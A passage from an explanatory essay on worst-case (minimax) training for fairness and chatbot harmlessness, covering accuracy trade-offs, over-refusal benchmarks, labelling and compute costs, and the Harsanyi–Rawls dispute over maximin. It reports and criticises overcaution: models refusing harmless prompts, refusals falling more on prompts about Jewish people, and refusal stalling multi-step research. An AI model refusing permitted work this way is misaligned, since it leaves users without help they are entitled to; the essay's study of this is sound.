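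Unequal group sizes can magnify the loss in overall accuracy. Suppose 90% of patients survive, and a model correctly predicts the outcome for 99% of survivors and 20% of those who die. Its overall accuracy is 91.1%. If retraining changes those figures to 79% and 70%, overall accuracy falls to 78.1%, although the average of the two groups rises from 59.5% to 74.5%. On MIMIC-III, minimax training also lowered accuracy averaged over patients, while accuracy averaged over the eight groups rose by 16 points.

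The cost also depends on how far the developer goes. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, study predictions of a number, such as income, under demographic parity. Their "minimax" refers to the best achievable rate of statistical estimation, not to worst-group training, but their trade-off curve is useful here. If a predictor may keep a share $\alpha$ of the original unfairness, the lowest extra error is

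$$(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\times(\text{extra error under exact parity}).$$

Halving the unfairness therefore costs less than 9% of what removing it entirely would cost. But the unfairness measure is a squared distance, so halving it shrinks the distance itself by only 29%. Halving the distance costs 25% of the full amount, and removing the rest costs three times as much, which is a good reason to aim for a tolerance instead of exact equality.

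### Compliance by inaction

A system can also comply by doing nothing. A classifier that always predicts negative has no false positives, and a lender that approves nobody has no approval gap. A chatbot that refuses everything satisfies every reading of harmlessness that doesn't count refusal as harm. If an inactive system has a loss of zero under every reading, it is a minimax solution. Adding readings can raise a useful system's worst-case loss while the inactive system's loss stays at zero, so a longer list can make inaction look better.

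Partial inaction is harder to notice. In the lending example, the bank could approve 20 of the 50 creditworthy applicants in group A and 10 of the 20 in group B, and refuse everyone else. The gaps between the groups would be 0.10 in approval rates, 0.10 in true positive rates and zero in precision. This classifier turns away 40 people who would repay, yet at a tolerance of 0.10 it passes under all three readings, while the perfect classifier, which approves all of those people, fails.

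For chatbots, the corresponding problem is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured it in 21 open-weight models, most of them older, using OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts. The table shows five of the models.

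| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Across all 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen had lower rates of both than Llama and Airavata, so much of their over-refusal was not needed for safety. The rates of unsafe answers are less certain than the refusal rates, because they varied substantially depending on which language model judged the answers.

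Safety training can make a model refuse more harmless prompts. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports that one model fully refused 26.2% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset before safety training, 39.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 30.1% after training with the paper's own method. But the paper's method also produced more partial refusals. Counting both kinds, the rates were 28.4%, 40.9% and 39.8%, so the paper's method refused almost as often as ordinary fine-tuning. The paper counts partial refusals separately because they may still contain a useful answer.

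Newer models also differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or other tightly controlled target. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates cover all three kinds of prompt, so they do not measure over-refusal alone.

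A better measure is Youden's $J$, here the share of the most dangerous prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dangerous prompts, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues think this reflects the company's access system more than the models' reasoning about each case.

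Refusals are especially disruptive in automated research, where one refusal can stop a whole series of steps. If a model has an independent 5% chance of refusing each step, it will finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

The usual remedy is a floor on usefulness:

$$\min_h\max_{r\in R}L_r(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(h)\ge u_0,$$

where $U(h)$ measures usefulness and $u_0$ is the least the developer will accept. It works like the cap $\gamma$ on group losses, except that it limits how far the search for a low worst-case loss can go. Judged only by unsafe answers, Falcon is the best of the five models above. If a model may refuse at most 5% of harmless prompts, the best choice is Qwen, whose rate of unsafe answers is only 0.16 points higher.

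Sometimes a floor shows that the requirements conflict. If the bank must approve at least 60 of the 70 creditworthy applicants, no classifier passes under all three readings at a tolerance of 0.10. A floor on total approvals would be weaker, because the bank could meet it by approving people who will default. The earlier retraining example had this weakness because it fixed the total at 70 approvals.

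Setting a floor on a chatbot's usefulness requires agreement about which prompts are harmless. A prompt that invites humiliation may be harmless under a reading that counts only physical harm, but harmful under a broader one. A floor that rewards answering such prompts works against the broader reading. Developers can avoid this by measuring usefulness on prompts that have at least one helpful answer acceptable under every admissible reading.

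An average floor can also miss refusals that fall mostly on one group. In a test on statements about different groups, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused a user who had only expressed pride in being Jewish. A separate floor for each group would catch this, but it would require enough harmless prompts about each one.

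### Data and labels

*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* shows that a developer who trains one model for $k$ groups needs roughly $k$ times as much data as for one group if they collect the same amount from each. That is on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is again the flexibility of the model class and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. Choosing what to collect as training proceeds takes far fewer examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) gives an algorithm that works much like MinimaxFair but draws new data in every round. It fits a model to examples from the current mixture of groups, then updates the groups' weights using a separate, smaller sample from every group.

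Fitting a flexible model takes many examples, but measuring a fixed model's loss takes few, however flexible its class. The algorithm therefore fits models on the mixture, and only the loss measurements have to cover every group. Its guarantee allows extra error in proportion to the best achievable worst-case loss. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) removes that allowance and keeps the earlier total of about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring slowly growing factors. With $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, and ignoring constants, the total falls from 4 million examples to 404,000.

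Different readings of a value can all be applied to the same cases, which changes how much data is needed. Take a filter that decides whether to block a chatbot's reply, trained under ten readings of harm. A standard argument, which no source here applies to readings, implies that the number of distinct cases needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of readings, so about 400,000 cases would be enough. But if people label every case under every reading, they have to make ten judgements per case, or 4 million in total.

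The theorem may also help with this, because it allows any $k$ distributions of cases and labels, including ones with the same cases but different labels. A developer could therefore treat each reading as a distribution, label most cases only under the readings that currently have weight, and label small samples under all ten. The number of judgements would again be about 404,000. This inference requires a reading that gives each case its own label, so it does not cover gaps between groups. The total also leaves out the extra cases that certification needs to make up for the loss of test power.

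Nested readings also require fewer labels. A reply that fails when only physical harm counts will also fail when emotional harm is added, so a labeller has to consider the second reading only for replies that pass the first.

### Computation

The extra computation can be negligible or prohibitive, depending on the method. Group DRO and RMOD each added less than 5% to the running time of comparable methods, but MinimaxFair may have to fit hundreds of complete models.

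When the worst case is taken over readings of a value, scoring the responses may take more compute than the adversary's calculations. If a language model judges a million training responses under ten readings one at a time, it makes ten million judgements. The developer can avoid most of these judgements by scoring a small sample under every reading to estimate the weights, then scoring each remaining response under one reading drawn according to those weights. However, a small sample may miss a rare but serious failure.

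### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's defence

Whether worst-case guarantees are worth these drawbacks depends partly on an old dispute about caution. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects that maximin ignores how likely each outcome is. He imagines someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash.

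Harsanyi gives no numbers, so let the dull job in New York be worth 20, the excellent job in Chicago 100 and death in a crash −100,000. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, the expected value of choosing Chicago is about 99.9. A person following maximin compares only the worst outcomes, 20 and −100,000, and would choose New York even if the chance were one in a trillion. A person who maximizes expected value would prefer New York only if the chance were above about one in 1,250.

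Harsanyi argues that someone who follows maximin in effect treats the worst outcome as nearly certain. He also rejects the defense that the probabilities are unknown. When someone chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, the choice implies a view about whether the candidate's chance of winning is above or below one half.

John Rawls defended maximin for an unusual decision, which he called the original position, where people choose the basic principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) accepts that maximin is usually a bad rule and gives an example. One option pays 0 or $n$, and the other pays $1/n$ or 1, depending on circumstances. With $n=1{,}000$, following maximin means choosing the second option and giving up a chance of 1,000 to secure a minimum of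 0.001.

Rawls thinks maximin becomes plausible when people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and have other options that could lead to results they could hardly accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* notes that he later gave the first condition only a minor role. The article also answers the numerical example by saying that taking the guaranteed amount is sensible for a person who needs $1/n$ to stay alive. Harsanyi could accept that answer, because the safe option also has the higher expected value if death counts as bad enough. He grants that maximin can lead to good decisions, but only where maximising expected value would lead to nearly the same ones.

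His objection is strongest against uncertainty sets that contain very unlikely populations. If a developer has good evidence that a population will almost never occur, it is hard to justify making the model less accurate for everyone else to protect against it, unless failure on that population would be catastrophic and the loss of accuracy is small.

Unlike a remote possibility, the worst-off group consists of actual people, and the question is how much priority they should have. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things". Harsanyi objects to the fairness standard too. If there is one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, he says, maximin gives it to the one who is dying of cancer and will gain only a few months, instead of the one it would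 restore to full health. Rawls replied that the principle was meant for large institutions, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that a health service faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients, which seems right. Minimax training is hardest to defend when it helps the worst-off group only a tiny amount and makes everyone else much worse off.

The probability objection is much weaker for readings, because the failure rate under each reading already reflects how rare an event is. If a chatbot causes physical harm in one conversation in ten million, its failure rate under a reading that counts physical harm is 0.00001%, which passes at any ordinary tolerance. A very severe harm would need a stricter tolerance or a loss that accounts for severity. The election bet does not apply to readings either, because no future event will settle what harmlessness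 means.

Harsanyi's point about hidden weights still holds. In the earlier example, chatbot A failed 2% of the time under nine readings and 40% under the tenth, while chatbot B failed 6% and 30% of the time. Minimax picks B. With a weight of $w$ on the tenth reading and the rest spread over the other nine, the average failure rate in percent is $2+38w$ for A and $6+24w$ for B, so B has the lower average only if $w$ is above about 29%. A developer who chooses B should be able to explain why one reading out of ten deserves that much weight, for example because it is the only one that counts humiliation.

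Rawls's conditions also suggest when a worst-case standard makes sense for readings. His second condition supports requiring a system to pass at a set tolerance more than it supports minimizing the largest loss without limit, since there may be little to gain from improving a system that already passes. The third holds if failing under some reading would be intolerable to the people affected. When no available system passes, as in the lending example with its floor of 60 approvals, maximin does not secure an acceptable minimum, and Rawls's defence gives no reason to choose the minimax system. The case for maximin is also weaker when mistakes are easy to reverse. Rawls's parties cannot change their choice, whereas a developer can usually retrain a chatbot, though retraining will not undo serious harm to a user.
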